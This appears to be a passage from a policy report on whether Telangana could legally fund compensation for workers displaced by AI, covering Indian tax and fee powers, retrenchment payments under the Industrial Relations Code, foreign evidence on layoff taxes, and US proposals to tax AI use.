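The obstacle is Article 276, which caps the total of these taxes at Rs 2,500 a year for any one person, and a company counts as a person. An AI developer of any size would therefore owe at most about $26 a year. If all 500 or so GCCs in the state paid the maximum, Telangana would collect Rs 12.5 lakh a year, enough to give six people the hypothetical Rs 2 lakh each.

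The state could raise more from employees, but it already takes Rs 200 a month from those who earn over Rs 20,000 a month, which leaves only Rs 100 a year per person under the Rs 2,500 cap. Collecting that from all 9.39 lakh IT workers would bring in about Rs 9.4 crore a year, paid by the people Reddy wants to protect. Parliament last raised the cap in 1988, from Rs 250, and raising it again would require another constitutional amendment.

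### Electricity

Telangana has one tax power that could raise substantial revenue from the AI industry. Entry 53 of the State List covers taxes on the "consumption or sale of electricity", and AI data centres use a lot of it. A one-gigawatt data centre like the one Tata plans would use 8.76 billion units (kilowatt-hours) a year at full load. At a hypothetical rate of 10 paise a unit, it would owe about Rs 88 crore a year.

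A special tax on data centres' electricity would have a solid legal basis, but it would have almost nothing to do with people credits, because a data centre in Hyderabad may serve customers in Singapore and a model that displaces graduates in Hyderabad may run in Virginia. Reddy's promise of data centres powered by green energy is also a large part of his pitch to investors, and the tax would undercut it.

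### Calling it a fee

States have broader powers to charge fees than to impose taxes. The Concurrent List includes "social security and social insurance; employment and unemployment" in Entry 23 and "welfare of labour" in Entry 24, and Entry 47 allows fees on any subject in the list. Karnataka cited Entries 23 and 24 as the basis for its gig workers Act, and people credits would need the same basis. Telangana might have the power to impose the charge if a court classed it as a fee, but a tax would fail because no entry in the State List authorizes it.

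The Supreme Court drew the classic distinction between a tax and a fee in 1954, in *Shirur Mutt*, a case about a Hindu monastery. It described a tax as "a compulsory exaction of money by public authority for public purposes", and a fee as a charge for a special service. Madras had required religious institutions to pay a share of their income towards the cost of supervising them. The money went into the state's general account, and the state had not tied the amount to what it spent on supervision. The Court held that the charge was a tax, which Madras had no power to impose.

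Judges have since relaxed the test for a fee. The payer need not get a service of equal value, and the main benefit may go to someone else. In *Dewan Chand Builders v. Union of India* (2011), the Supreme Court considered a charge of 1 to 2 percent of construction costs that funds the welfare of building workers. It held that the charge was a fee because the money went into a separate fund for a defined purpose, not into general revenue. But an Act of Parliament imposed that charge, so the Court did not have to decide whether a state could have done so.

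*Koluthara Exports v. State of Kerala* (2002) is more worrying for people credits. Kerala made fish exporters pay a share of their sales into a separate welfare fund for fishermen. The Supreme Court ruled for the exporters. Although they made money from the fishermen's work, they did not employ the fishermen and received no service in return for the payment, so Kerala could not justify the levy as a fee or under its power over social security.

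An AI developer has even less connection with the people it would be paying for. Kerala's fish exporters at least bought the fishermen's catch. A company that sells a model to a Hyderabad bank has never employed the bank's staff, bought anything from them or dealt with the graduates the bank didn't hire. Reddy's moral argument is that the developer profits from their loss, but the exporters profited from the fishermen and that was not enough to justify charging them. A state welfare fee on developers would therefore probably fail, though this is an inference from a case about fish exporters, and a court might take a broader view of harm caused by technology.

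A fee on employers would have a better chance. The bank has a payroll in Hyderabad, and it employs or used to employ many of the people a fund would help. Its position is close to the builder's in *Dewan Chand*. The case for a fee is weaker for graduates who were never hired. Entry 23 mentions unemployment, so the state can make laws to help them, but a bank could argue that it has no more connection with an unsuccessful applicant than an exporter has with a fisherman.

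The design of the charge would matter more than its name. Reddy's use of "taxed" would not invalidate a properly designed fee, but a charge that paid for general spending would not qualify as a fee, whatever the law called it. Keeping the money in a separate fund, publishing the accounts and starting benefits soon after companies first pay would all help the state defend the charge as a fee. The Karnataka judge's questions about unspent labour funds suggest that courts consider how states use the money as well as the purpose stated in the law.

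### Developers with no office in Telangana

Under Article 245, a state legislature makes laws for its own territory, but those laws can reach companies based elsewhere. In *State of Bombay v. R.M.D. Chamarbaugwala* (1957), a company ran prize competitions through a newspaper it printed in Bangalore. Many readers in Bombay entered, and the company collected entries and money there. The Supreme Court allowed Bombay to tax the competitions because the connection with the state was real and the tax related to that connection.

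Telangana could make a similar argument about a developer with thousands of paying customers in Hyderabad, but the argument would work only for a charge that the state otherwise had the power to impose. It would not justify a tax on imported AI services, which Article 286 forbids however many customers the developer has.

Telangana would also have trouble collecting the tax from foreign developers. If a developer in California ignored the bill, the state would have no local bank account or building to seize, and American courts generally don't enforce other countries' tax claims. The state could make the customer pay on the developer's behalf, as the Union does with GST on services that Indian businesses import. In practice, the tax would then fall on AI users, such as a bank with an office in Hyderabad.

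Some AI developers, including Google and Microsoft, have large campuses in Hyderabad. But the subsidiary that runs a campus may not be the company that sells the AI service, and the law treats the two as separate.

Tax treaties matter mostly for taxes on income, which a state can't impose. Under India's treaty with the United States, India may tax an American company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" in India, such as a fixed office or certain kinds of agent, and then only the profits connected with that establishment. A subsidiary in Hyderabad does not count as a permanent establishment merely because the American company owns it. So even if Reddy persuaded the Union to tax AI developers' profits, a developer that sold everything from California might owe nothing.

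India can tax some royalties paid to foreign companies that have no permanent establishment there, but the Supreme Court narrowed this power in *Engineering Analysis Centre of Excellence v. Commissioner of Income Tax* (2021). It held that payments for ordinary software licences were not royalties under the relevant tax treaties. The same reasoning probably applies to a subscription to an AI model, which gives the customer even fewer rights over the software.

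In 2016 the Union created an "equalisation levy" on payments to foreign companies for online advertising, and kept it outside income tax law so that India's tax treaties would not apply. It later extended the levy to online sales, but had abolished both versions by April 2025 after years of American objections. Parliament could create a similar levy on AI services under its power over taxes not listed in the Constitution, but Telangana has no such power.

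A treaty could also override a charge that a state could otherwise impose. Under Article 253, Parliament can pass any law needed to carry out an international agreement, even on a subject that normally belongs to the states. If India promised a trading partner not to put special charges on AI companies, Parliament could make Telangana keep that promise.

### The firmest ground

| Form | Who can impose it | Main obstacle | How certain |
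|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on profits | Parliament | States may tax only farm income | Settled |
| Tax on AI services from abroad or another state | Parliament | Articles 246A and 286 | Settled |
| Tax on AI services sold within Telangana | Parliament and the state | GST Council, and easy avoidance | Power settled, separate state rate untested |
| Tax on each displaced job | Parliament | Not in the State List | Inference, fairly safe |
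| Tax on professions and employment | The state | Cap of Rs 2,500 a year | Settled |
| Tax on data centres' electricity | The state | Little connection with lost jobs | Settled |
| Welfare fee on AI developers | Probably not the state | They don't employ the people who would benefit | Inference from *Koluthara* |
| Welfare fee on employers | Parliament, and probably the state | Possible conflict with Union labour law | Inference from *Dewan Chand* |

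The professions tax is the most legally certain option, but it would raise almost nothing. Among the forms that could pay meaningful compensation and still resemble people credits, a welfare fee on employers in Telangana has the strongest legal basis. But it would charge the banks, IT companies and GCCs that Reddy is trying to attract, and leave out the developers worth trillions.

An employer could also challenge such a fee by arguing, as the platforms are doing in Karnataka, that Parliament has already dealt with the subject. Union law covers provident funds, sickness insurance and the dismissal of workers. Telangana could largely remove that risk by getting the President's assent. Under Article 254, a state law with that assent prevails within the state over an earlier Union law, unless Parliament later overrides it. Karnataka's Act has only the governor's assent, which is one reason it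 is vulnerable.

However, the President acts on the advice of the Union cabinet, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court advised that judges can't set the President a deadline. Reddy's party is in opposition nationally, so he would need the approval of a rival government. That government's lawyer has just backed the platforms' challenge to a fee of 50 paise a delivery.

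## India's charge on employers for each dismissed worker

India already makes employers pay when they dismiss a worker for business reasons, whether or not AI took over the work. The Industrial Relations Code, 2020, a Union law in force since 21 November 2025, requires compensation that rises with length of service and a smaller payment for retraining. These payments are the closest equivalent in Indian law to people credits, which The Siasat Daily describes as a charge for every lost job, but the employer has to make them, not the company that sold the AI.

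The Code calls this kind of dismissal retrenchment. The term covers an employer ending a worker's service for any reason other than punishment. It does not cover voluntary retirement, retirement at the normal age or the expiry of a fixed-term contract.

### What an employer owes

A dismissed worker with at least a year's continuous service gets 15 days' average pay for each completed year. A final part-year of more than six months counts as a full year. The employer must also give a month's written notice with reasons, or pay a month's wages instead. The Industrial Disputes Act of 1947 required much the same.

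The retraining payment is new. Indian Kanoon's *Section 83 in The Industrial Relations Code, 2020* (2020) requires the employer to contribute 15 days' wages to a Worker Re-skilling Fund for every retrenched worker, however long the worker has served. This is in addition to the compensation, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Social Infrastructure, Employment and Human Development* (2021). The Ministry of Labour and Employment's *Industrial Relations (Central) Rules, 2026* (2026) give the employer ten days to transfer the money. Officials must pass it on to the worker within 45 days of the retrenchment.

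Labour officials receive half a month's pay from the employer and send the same amount to the worker. Although the arrangement is called a fund, they don't pool the money, so one company's payment never helps another company's staff. The worker is supposed to spend the money on new skills, but the rules include no check that she does. In practice, it is a small, late addition to her severance pay.

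Take a software tester in Hyderabad who earns Rs 50,000 a month and whose employer retrenches her after exactly six years. Counting 15 days as half a month, the employer owes:

| | If all her pay counts as wages | If only half counts |
|---|---|---|
| Retrenchment compensation (15 days × 6 years) | Rs 1,50,000 | Rs 75,000 |
| Re-skilling payment (15 days) | Rs 25,000 | Rs 12,500 |
| Total | Rs 1,75,000 | Rs 87,500 |
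| Extra if she gets no notice (one month) | Rs 50,000 | Rs 25,000 |

The two columns differ because the Code's definition of wages excludes up to half of total pay when it comes as items such as a house rent allowance. IT companies often pay much of a salary as allowances. Suchita Dutta, who runs the Indian Staffing Federation, said in Business Standard's *Labour codes' first year marked by state-level delays, regulatory gaps* (2026) that the industry had still not restructured these salaries. The lower figures may therefore be more realistic for many testers.

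With six years' service, she would also get a gratuity, a lump sum of roughly Rs 1.7 lakh if all her pay counts towards it. She would get this even if she resigned, so it isn't a charge for dismissing her.

The upper total of Rs 1.75 lakh is close to the Rs 2 lakh per person assumed in the earlier examples of people credits, so existing law already entitles a mid-career employee to a similar amount. An employee with the same salary but only one year's service would get at most Rs 50,000, half of it from the re-skilling payment.

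### Whether a software tester counts as a worker

These payments are only for a "worker", which the Code defines by the kind of work a person does. The definition includes people who do skilled, technical, operational or clerical work. It excludes managers and administrators at any salary, and supervisors who earn more than Rs 18,000 a month. Maharashtra's labour minister cited that ceiling in IANS's *Retrenched workers to receive reskilling funds within 45 days* (2026).

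The pay ceiling does not apply to technical staff. A tester who spends her days writing and running tests is probably a worker, even if she earns Rs 2 lakh a month. If she mainly assigns work to a team and appraises its members, she is probably a supervisor, and almost all supervisors in Hyderabad software companies earn more than the Rs 18,000 ceiling.

Indian courts look at a person's main duties and give little weight to the job title. In 2022, a labour court in Chennai applied the 1947 Act, which had a similar definition, and ordered TCS to reinstate an engineer it had dismissed in 2015. TCS had argued that he was a manager. The ruling suggests that the tester has a good case, but it came seven years after the engineer lost his job, and few people would wait that long for Rs 1.75 lakh.

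### A Telangana fund still in draft

The re-skilling fund was probably not operating in Telangana in early December 2026. The Code requires the "appropriate Government" to set one up. For most private companies, including IT companies, that is the state government. For railways, mines and banks, it is the Union government, which created its own fund on 8 May 2026, according to Taxmann's *Govt. Establishes Worker Re-skilling Fund Under IR Code* (2026).

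The Government of Telangana drafted its version, the *Industrial Relations (Telangana State) Rules, 2026* (2026), in February 2026. The draft rules keep the Union's ten-day deadline for employers to pay but count the 45 days from when the state receives the money, so a worker could wait 55 days, ten more than the Code allows. The compliance firm Simpliance still listed the rules as a draft on 26 June.

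In September the Union's labour secretary said all states might issue final rules by 31 October, according to Business Standard's *All states, UTs may notify labour code rules by Oct 31* (2026). On 20 November a senior ministry official said 14 or 15 states and territories still had no rules. Five days later, Hindustan Times' *One year since labour reforms introduced, only 3 states notify, enforce rules* (2026) reported that only three states had issued and were enforcing rules. Its count may be lower because it also considered enforcement. No final rules for Telangana have come to light, though the state could have issued them without much press coverage.

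In the meantime, a retrenched tester in Hyderabad still gets compensation for her six years' service, which comes directly from her employer and doesn't depend on the fund. For the other Rs 25,000, the Union government says that employers in states without new rules should follow the central ones along with existing state regulations, News Arena reported. But the central rules require employers to pay into accounts run by Union labour officials, who don't normally deal with private IT companies, so her employer may owe the money and have no obvious place to send it.

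Maharashtra has got further. On 2 December its labour minister said employers must pay into an account at the district labour office, which will transfer the money to the worker. Telangana could copy that system quickly, since its own draft needs little more than a bank account and a notification.

### Ways to lose a job without being retrenched

An employer can avoid both payments by getting the tester to resign. A manager may tell her that she can leave today with a good reference or fail her next appraisal. If she signs a resignation letter, she has to prove that the company forced her to. Many people in her position would rather look for another job than start a dispute that future employers might hear about.

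Companies can drop contract workers even more easily. Suppose a staffing firm employs the tester and places her at a bank's GCC. When the bank no longer needs her, it ends its order with the staffing firm and owes her no retrenchment compensation. The staffing firm owes her that compensation only if it dismisses her, not if it finds her another client or her fixed-term contract ends. Contract staffing has also been the fastest-growing part of Indian tech employment.

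New recruits receive little when they are dismissed. Someone dismissed after eight months has no right to retrenchment compensation, though the wording on the re-skilling payment seems to include them. Apprentices don't count as workers under the Code. Under the Code, employers should also ordinarily retrench the most recently hired person in a category first, so the people with the smallest claims are often dismissed first.

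Graduates whom a company never hires get nothing under the Code. The bank in the earlier example retrenched nobody, so it owes nothing for the 60 graduates it did not hire.

The rules produce some information that Telangana lacks. An employer that retrenches a worker with a year's service must notify the government within three days of giving notice or paying wages in place of it. If it later wants to fill a job of the same kind, it must offer the job first to anyone it retrenched in the previous year. A company that blamed AI and then hired lower-paid people for the same work without making that offer would be breaking the law. Telangana could publish a monthly count of the notices as a start on the estimate of job losses Reddy asked for in February, though the count would leave out every forced resignation.

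### Two disputes at IT companies

Both gaps came up in 2025, in disputes that began before the Code took effect. In February, Infosys dismissed more than 300 trainees at its Mysuru campus in Karnataka after they failed internal tests. An employees' group, the Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate (NITES), complained to the Union government, which asked the state to investigate. Karnataka labour officials found no violation because the dismissed people were trainees, not regular employees, so the rules on layoffs did not apply. On that reasoning, a company can recruit graduates, train them for months and dismiss them without paying any charge.

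When TCS laid off staff later that year, NITES and a Karnataka union accused the company of pressing people to resign, and in November the labour office in Pune summoned TCS over employees' complaints. Press reports said TCS was offering some long-serving staff as much as two years' pay to leave. The Code's formula gives only three months' pay for six years' service, so the legal minimum hardly mattered to those staff, though it mattered more to people offered little or nothing.

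Neither dispute could test the re-skilling fund, because it did not yet exist.

### What layoff charges did in the United States

The United States has charged employers for layoffs since the 1930s, through a system called experience rating. Each state taxes employers to pay for unemployment benefits, and a company pays a higher rate if its former staff have claimed more benefits, whatever its reason for laying them off.

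The tax rate is capped, so a company that lays off many people every winter pays only part of the cost of their benefits. *Unemployment Insurance Taxes and the Cyclical and Seasonal Properties of Unemployment* (David Card and Phillip Levine, 1994) compared states and industries where companies paid different shares of this cost, and found fewer temporary layoffs where companies paid more. It estimated that charging companies the full cost would cut temporary layoffs by about half in the depths of a recession. The charge may have much less effect on a company that replaces a tester with AI, because it doesn't expect to call the tester back, as employers do in temporary layoffs.

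A more recent study, Andrew Johnston's *Unemployment Insurance Taxes and Labor Demand* (2021), used administrative records of Florida employers to examine what happens after the tax bill arrives. In Florida, a company's tax rate rises with the benefits its former workers have claimed until it reaches a maximum. Companies just below and just above that point are otherwise much alike, but only those below it face a higher rate when claims rise. If the relationship between claims and hiring also changes at that point, the tax is the likely reason.

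Johnston found that higher taxes substantially reduced hiring and employment but had no effect on layoffs or wages. He calculated that this way of paying for benefits accounted for 12 percent of unemployment after the Great Recession. That figure is less certain than his finding about Florida companies because it extends results from one state to the whole country. His result on layoffs doesn't contradict Card and Levine, because he measured how companies reacted to a tax they already had to pay, while Card and Levine measured whether the prospect of paying discouraged layoffs.

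This is worrying because the Florida tax seems to have discouraged hiring even though it was a small part of a full-time salary. The usual maximum was 5.4 percent of the first $7,000 of a worker's annual pay, or $378 a year. One reason for the effect may be that an employer with high turnover pays the tax again for each replacement.

A Hyderabad company pays India's charge once, when it dismisses the tester, and the payment doesn't make her replacement more expensive to employ. In Florida, by contrast, the layoffs raise the tax the company pays on everyone it still employs and everyone it hires over the next few years. Telangana could avoid that harm by keeping the charge a single payment.

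American employers also fight unemployment claims. Washington State charged all employers the same unemployment insurance tax rate until federal law pushed it to adopt experience rating in 1985. *The Effects of the Unemployment Insurance Payroll Tax on Wages, Employment, Claims and Denials* (Anderson and Meyer, 2000) found some evidence that workers then made fewer claims and that the state denied more of them. An employer that pays for each claim has a reason to argue that the worker quit. A bigger charge in Hyderabad would give employers the same reason to ask workers to resign.

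### The French tax on dismissing older workers

France's Delalande contribution was closer to the Indian charge because the employer paid it once, at dismissal. From 1987, a company that dismissed a worker aged 55 or over owed the unemployment insurance system a few months of that worker's pay. In 1992 the government lowered the age to 50. From 1999, companies with at least 50 employees owed two to twelve months' pay, depending on the worker's age. France abolished the tax in 2008.

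The 1992 reform exempted employers from the tax when they dismissed workers whom they had hired from unemployment after the age of 50, which allowed economists to measure the tax's effect on hiring. In *The Perverse Effects of Partial Employment Protection Reform*, Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Béatrice Sédillot (2008) compared unemployed people just over 50 with those just under 50, before and after the change. After the exemption, the older group's chances of finding work rose significantly relative to the younger group's. This suggests that employers had been avoiding older applicants because they might later have to pay to dismiss them. The evidence that the tax prevented dismissals was much weaker.

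The comparison may overstate the harm. A company choosing between a man of 49 and a man of 51 now had a reason to prefer the 51-year-old, whom it would never have to pay the tax for dismissing. Some of the older group's gain could therefore have come from jobs that would otherwise have gone to the younger group. Still, the study is a warning for any scheme that protects one group of workers. If Telangana charged extra for dismissing people under 25, some employers would hire people of 26 instead.

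### How large a charge could be

Defenders of a layoff charge can reply that India's is much smaller than France's. A French company at the top of the 1999 scale owed a year's pay, which for the tester would be Rs 6 lakh, while the Indian re-skilling payment is Rs 25,000. Even with the compensation added, an employer that sees a one-in-ten chance of retrenching a recruit after six years would expect to pay Rs 17,500 on average. That is about 0.5 percent of the Rs 36 lakh it would pay her in salary over those years, and seems unlikely to decide whether she gets the job.

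There is a good theoretical case for charging employers when they dismiss workers. In *The Joint Design of Unemployment Insurance and Employment Protection*, Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole (2008) start from a simple model in which the state pays benefits to dismissed workers and each employer pays a tax equal to the benefits its own dismissed workers receive. The employer then dismisses someone only if the saving is larger than the cost to the public. They then show why the best tax may be lower in practice, for example because a company in trouble may not have the cash to pay it.

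The studies support part of this reply. None of them tested a one-time charge of half a month's pay, so the claim that its side effects are small is inferred from its size. A Florida tax that looked small on paper reduced hiring, which casts some doubt on that claim. But Florida's tax fell on continuing employment and India's charge does not, so a modest single payment is probably safe. The French evidence suggests that charges worth many months' pay are not safe.

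A modest charge also won't save many jobs. If AI tools that do the tester's work cost Rs 5,000 a month, her employer saves Rs 45,000 a month and recovers the full Rs 1.75 lakh in just under four months. This doesn't count against Reddy's idea, since he wanted compensation, but the charge can fund only a limited amount of it. The tester would have three and a half months' pay while she looked for work, and the colleague with one year's service would have one month's pay.

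Telangana could raise these amounts without passing a new law. The Code lets the responsible government, which for private IT companies is the state, change the number of days' pay used to calculate retrenchment compensation. Raising it from 15 to 30 would double the tester's compensation to Rs 3 lakh. Officials would not have to prove that AI was the cause, and Reddy would not need the President's assent. But a general increase would also apply to factories and hotels that cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, and it would give every employer a stronger reason to prefer contract staff.

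It would also still charge the employer rather than the AI developer, which is the wrong company if Reddy meant what he said about firms worth trillions. The Code lets the re-skilling fund receive money from other sources that the state prescribes. Telangana's draft lists grants from the Union and the state, and any other source the state names by order, which could in principle include AI developers. But section 83 allows the fund only to credit each retrenched worker with 15 days' wages, which the employer has already paid for. Only the Union can change the number of days the employer contributes, and Parliament would probably have to amend the Code before the fund could pay for anything else, such as a first job for a graduate.

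## Proposals to tax the use of AI in the United States and India

In 2026, American lawmakers proposed two ways to charge AI companies for the harm their products may do to workers. A Senate bill from June would take half the shares of every large AI company, while a House bill from August would tax AI sales to pay for public jobs. Counting lost jobs has been the hardest problem for people credits, and neither bill would require it, with one exception.

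The two bills are easy to confuse. In Deccan Chronicle's September 2026 interview *Taxing AI Necessary To Compensate Displaced Workers*, J.B. Mohapatra, a former chairman of India's Central Board of Direct Taxes, described a bill "moved in June 2026" that would put the tax into a trust fund and have the labour department distribute it as grants. That description is much closer to the August bill, sponsored by Representative Greg Casar of Texas. Casar also co-sponsored a bill in June, but it only ordered a study of AI's effect on American jobs since 2022, according to Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce AI Workforce Impact Study Act* (2026). That study resembles the count Reddy asked for in February.

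### The June bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent U.S. senator from Vermont, introduced the June tax bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825). It would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI. It counts income from AI data centres, computing equipment, advanced robots and models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, so it would cover chipmakers as well as developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some companies would first have to split off their AI business, and only that part would owe the tax.

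The companies would pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the US Treasury, leaving its existing owners with half of the company. If it later issued 10 million shares to staff or investors, it would have to issue the Treasury another 10 million.

A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and put its own representatives on company boards. Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year on healthcare, education, housing and payments to the public. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) cites estimates that the fund would start at about $7 trillion and pay each American around $1,000 in the first year. People who lost their jobs to AI would get the same amount as everyone else. The bill only authorises the spending, so Congress would still have to vote for the payments.

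The Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on 18 June, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026), and no later action was known as of early December. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

### Casar's tax to pay for public jobs

Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, published a separate plan three weeks before the Sanders bill. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) proposed a tax on AI providers that would fund a modern version of the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression. Casar wanted to measure both tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and the computing power used to process them. He also wanted a higher rate for AI used by big corporations.

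This plan led to H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Casar introduced it with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs on 6 August (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and it went to two committees. It has the same January deadline as the Sanders bill.

The August version dropped the measure of computing power. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, explains that a developer would owe the larger of two amounts:

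- 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processes
- 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with related companies

A developer that earns $10 billion from AI and processes tokens worth the same amount would owe $300 million, the larger of $200 million based on tokens and $300 million based on revenue. If it also gave away enough free use to raise the value of its tokens to $20 billion, it would owe $400 million. The token calculation determines the tax only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, so for most developers this "token tax" would be a tax on sales.

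The rates rise when unemployment, including people who have given up looking for work, goes above 5 percent. The government doesn't have to establish why unemployment rose, so an ordinary recession would raise the tax too. India's carbon scheme, by contrast, waived targets for refineries in a bad year. Unemployment is also a crude measure of displacement, because it doesn't count graduates who settle for other work.

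All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for at least 30 hours a week, with health cover, in fields such as childcare and housing. Up to a fifth of the money could go to training. The summary includes no requirement that applicants have lost a job to AI.

The exception on counting jobs concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which may have no seller to tax. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the company that runs such a model pays the tax if it uses the model "to reduce workforce costs". Officials would then again have to work out why a company had spent less on staff.

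### Three ways to measure use

A government could tax the number of tokens, the computing time or the money spent on AI. Take the foreign bank whose centre in Hyderabad hired 60 fewer graduates. Suppose it processes 60 billion tokens a year at Rs 200 per million, and each million tokens takes one chip five minutes. With these invented figures, the rates below would all raise the same amount:

| Tax base | The bank's use in a year | Rate | Tax |
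|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 60 billion | Rs 10 per million | Rs 6 lakh |
| Computing time | 5,000 chip-hours | Rs 120 per hour | Rs 6 lakh |
| Spending | Rs 1.2 crore | 5 percent | Rs 6 lakh |

Developers already count tokens for billing, which makes them look convenient to tax, but Wamhoff and colleagues point out that each company defines its own tokens and that two models can split the same prompt into different numbers of them. If the bank's supplier split text into 20 percent fewer tokens, the bank would do the same work and pay Rs 4.8 lakh. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the policy group American Action Forum, similarly asked in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) how anyone would identify a single token.

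Casar responded by adding the tax on revenue. In a New York Times interview, reposted as MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), he said that taxing the higher amount would stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token". This works mainly because it makes the definition matter less.

Computing time is harder for a seller to redefine, but a chip twice as fast would halve the tax on the same work. The bank also couldn't check the figure, since the chips may be in Virginia. Spending is the easiest of the three to audit because it appears on an invoice, but a tax on spending would still miss free models and AI bundled into other software.

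All three measures raise little compared with a charge per job. A charge of Rs 2 lakh for each of the 60 missing graduates came to Rs 1.2 crore, 20 times as much as the 5 percent tax would raise. The tax comes to Rs 10,000 per missing graduate, enough to pay Rs 2 lakh to three of them. A usage tax could still fund generous compensation if most customers cut few jobs, because those customers would pay it too. It would then be a form of insurance, in which the hospital that dismissed nobody would help pay for the bank's decision.

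### What falling prices would do

According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, the price of AI tokens fell roughly 200-fold a year for two years. That figure is probably for a fixed level of ability. What customers pay falls more slowly, because many of them move to better models.

Suppose the bank's price falls only tenfold, from Rs 200 to Rs 20 per million tokens:

| The bank's use after the price cut | Spending | Tax at Rs 10 per million tokens | Tax at 5 percent of spending |
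|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Rs 12 lakh | Rs 6 lakh | Rs 60,000 |
| 10 times as much | Rs 1.2 crore | Rs 60 lakh | Rs 6 lakh |
| 30 times as much | Rs 3.6 crore | Rs 1.8 crore | Rs 18 lakh |

A fixed charge per token keeps bringing in money as prices fall, but a charge that starts at 5 percent of the price becomes 50 percent after a tenfold fall and ten times the price after a 200-fold fall. Cheap, harmless uses would probably disappear first. The government could cut the charge each year, but it would have to predict prices, which is very difficult in this industry.

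A percentage charge never becomes that heavy, but its revenue falls unless use grows faster than prices drop. If a cheaper model let the bank do without another 60 graduates for half the money, the tax would bring in less while more people needed help. Casar argues that a direct tax on AI grows as unemployment grows. The number of tokens used would probably grow with unemployment, but their value, which his bill taxes, might not. The bill's rising rate would offset some of the lost revenue.

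### Offers from the industry

Some executives have said they would accept a tax like this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, to be "redistributed in some way" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). He called it a reasonable solution, though not in his economic interest. Casar's bill would tax revenue at the same rate, but Anthropic did not answer Osmonbekov's questions about whether it supports the proposed taxes.

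Anthropic also brought researchers together to discuss policy. At that meeting, the economists Lee Lockwood and Anton Korinek argued for taxes on token generation, robots and digital services, according to the Tax Foundation, a research group that opposes these taxes.

In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a surcharge of, for example, 10 percent on token charges. He chose a rate close to what he says American employers pay in payroll taxes, so that employers would save less tax by replacing a person with AI. The government would reserve the money for displaced workers and decide later how to pay it out.

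Weinberg's plan would let a government start before it knew who had lost what. The plan would suit Telangana poorly because the state would probably have to defend its charge as a fee, and the court in Karnataka has already asked about unspent welfare funds.

### Taxing windfalls, or taxing AI instead of wages

Alap Shah, an investor, co-wrote a report on AI and jobs that set off a fall in share prices in early 2026. In Bloomberg Law's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), he called for governments to consider taxing "incremental or windfall gains from AI" to cushion job losses. He feared that rising unemployment would cut consumer spending.

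A windfall tax would charge companies that profited from AI, whether they developed it or used it. An IT services company that used AI but passed all the savings to its clients would owe nothing. The tax would be hard to calculate because officials would need to estimate what a company would have earned without AI. If its profit rose from Rs 100 crore to Rs 120 crore, they would have to decide how much of the Rs 20 crore came from AI and how much from other causes, such as a weaker rupee or a good sales team. Estimating how many graduates a bank would have hired without AI involves much the same guesswork.

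Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, proposed a broader change in March 2026, saying the United States should "try to stop taxing labor" and tax AI instead (Angelo, 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*). He argues that taxes discourage whatever they fall on, and that governments should not discourage hiring when jobs are at risk.

US income tax raised $2.6 trillion in 2025. To replace it with a tax at Amodei's 3 percent, AI companies would need sales of about $87 trillion, well over twice the size of the American economy, which is a problem for Yang's proposal. Exempting only people who earn up to $100,000, who pay about 15 percent of the total, would still require $13 trillion of AI sales. Reddy couldn't make this swap anyway, because Indian states don't tax wages beyond the small professions tax.

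Other American bills would raise money from companies without measuring AI use. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) ties its funding to AI infrastructure and explicitly avoids taxing AI use. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to his *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Jobseekers would include graduates whom companies never hired.

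### The Indian discussion

Raghuram Rajan, an economist and former governor of the Reserve Bank of India, is the best-known Indian supporter of a usage tax. Deccan Chronicle's interviewer told Mohapatra that Rajan had recently called for a tax on companies' use of AI. Rajan's own statement has not been found, so his reasons and any rate he had in mind are unknown. By the newspaper's account, he would tax the bank in Hyderabad, whereas Reddy seems to have wanted to tax the bank's supplier.

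Mohapatra suggested a modest levy on AI consumption, modelled on a 5 percent charge that India once imposed on imported technology. The money from that charge went to a board that developed technology for Indian consumers. At the same rate, a levy on the bank's Rs 1.2 crore of imported AI would raise Rs 6 lakh. The Indian importer could pay the levy, as with GST, but only the Union government could impose it.

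Mohapatra would put the money in a national trust fund, probably under the labour ministry, to train and rehabilitate laid-off workers. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Tax Can Fund Safety Net For Workers Displaced By Automation* adds that companies could get tax incentives for retraining their own staff. Mohapatra also wanted the ministry to study displacement in each sector. He suggested that regulations could classify some jobs as irreplaceable by AI, but did not explain how officials would choose them.

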